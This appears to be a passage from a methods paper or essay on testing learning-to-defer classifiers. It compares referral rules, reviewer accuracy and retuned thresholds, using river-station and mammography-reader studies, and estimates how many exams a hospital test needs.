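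The referral rate matters just as much. When Yu and colleagues applied their rule to ten other river stations, it had the lowest cost at eight of them, given a perfect reviewer, by flagging every day at every station as unfamiliar and referring them all. When every rule referred half of the days and the reviewer was right 95% of the time, its cost was 1.773 per day, compared with 1.778 for the confidence rule. The order of the rules can also change with the referral rate. At the original station, a rejector trained on the weather and river data had the lowest cost at referral rates of 5% and 10%, while rules based on confidence had the lowest cost from 15% to 50%. This is a single, rather easy task, in which the month alone predicted warm days better than the classifier did, but the same problems exist in a hospital.

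If a new site supplies local cases for retuning the threshold, the other designs should get the same cases, and the test should use separate cases from the same site. Otherwise the comparison favors whichever rule had the local data.

Dvijotham and colleagues show a good way to test deferral with unfamiliar readers. They measured CoDoC's effect separately for each British reader whose answers were not in its training data. It improved sensitivity or specificity for every one, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity. But they compared each reader working with CoDoC only to the same reader working alone. To justify a learned band, they would also have had to compare it with a retuned threshold for the same readers.

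Mou and colleagues prove that the best decision depends on how accurate the reader is at the time, so the test needs to cover a later period. Their proof assumes that the reader changes but the link between images and diagnoses does not. In a hospital, both can change, so the test should record the model's accuracy and the readers' accuracy separately. If the gain disappears, it will then be clear which of the two estimates is out of date.

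A test can include many exams and still cover few readers or sites, as when three people read all ten thousand exams. Yu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole years, because days in the same year resemble each other. A hospital can resample whole sites or readers in the same way.

Leaving that problem aside, the break-even calculation also gives a minimum size for each test. A test needs about 870 exams, four times as many as before, to have a 95% chance of detecting the gain from distinguishing type B and type C and only a 5% chance of accepting a useless distinction. A useful parameter would then pass three independent tests about 86% of the time. For a difference of 0.03, each test needs about 87,000 exams. Few hospitals will ever have that many exams with confirmed diagnoses and readers' answers, and without them the sensible choice is to keep the retuned threshold.
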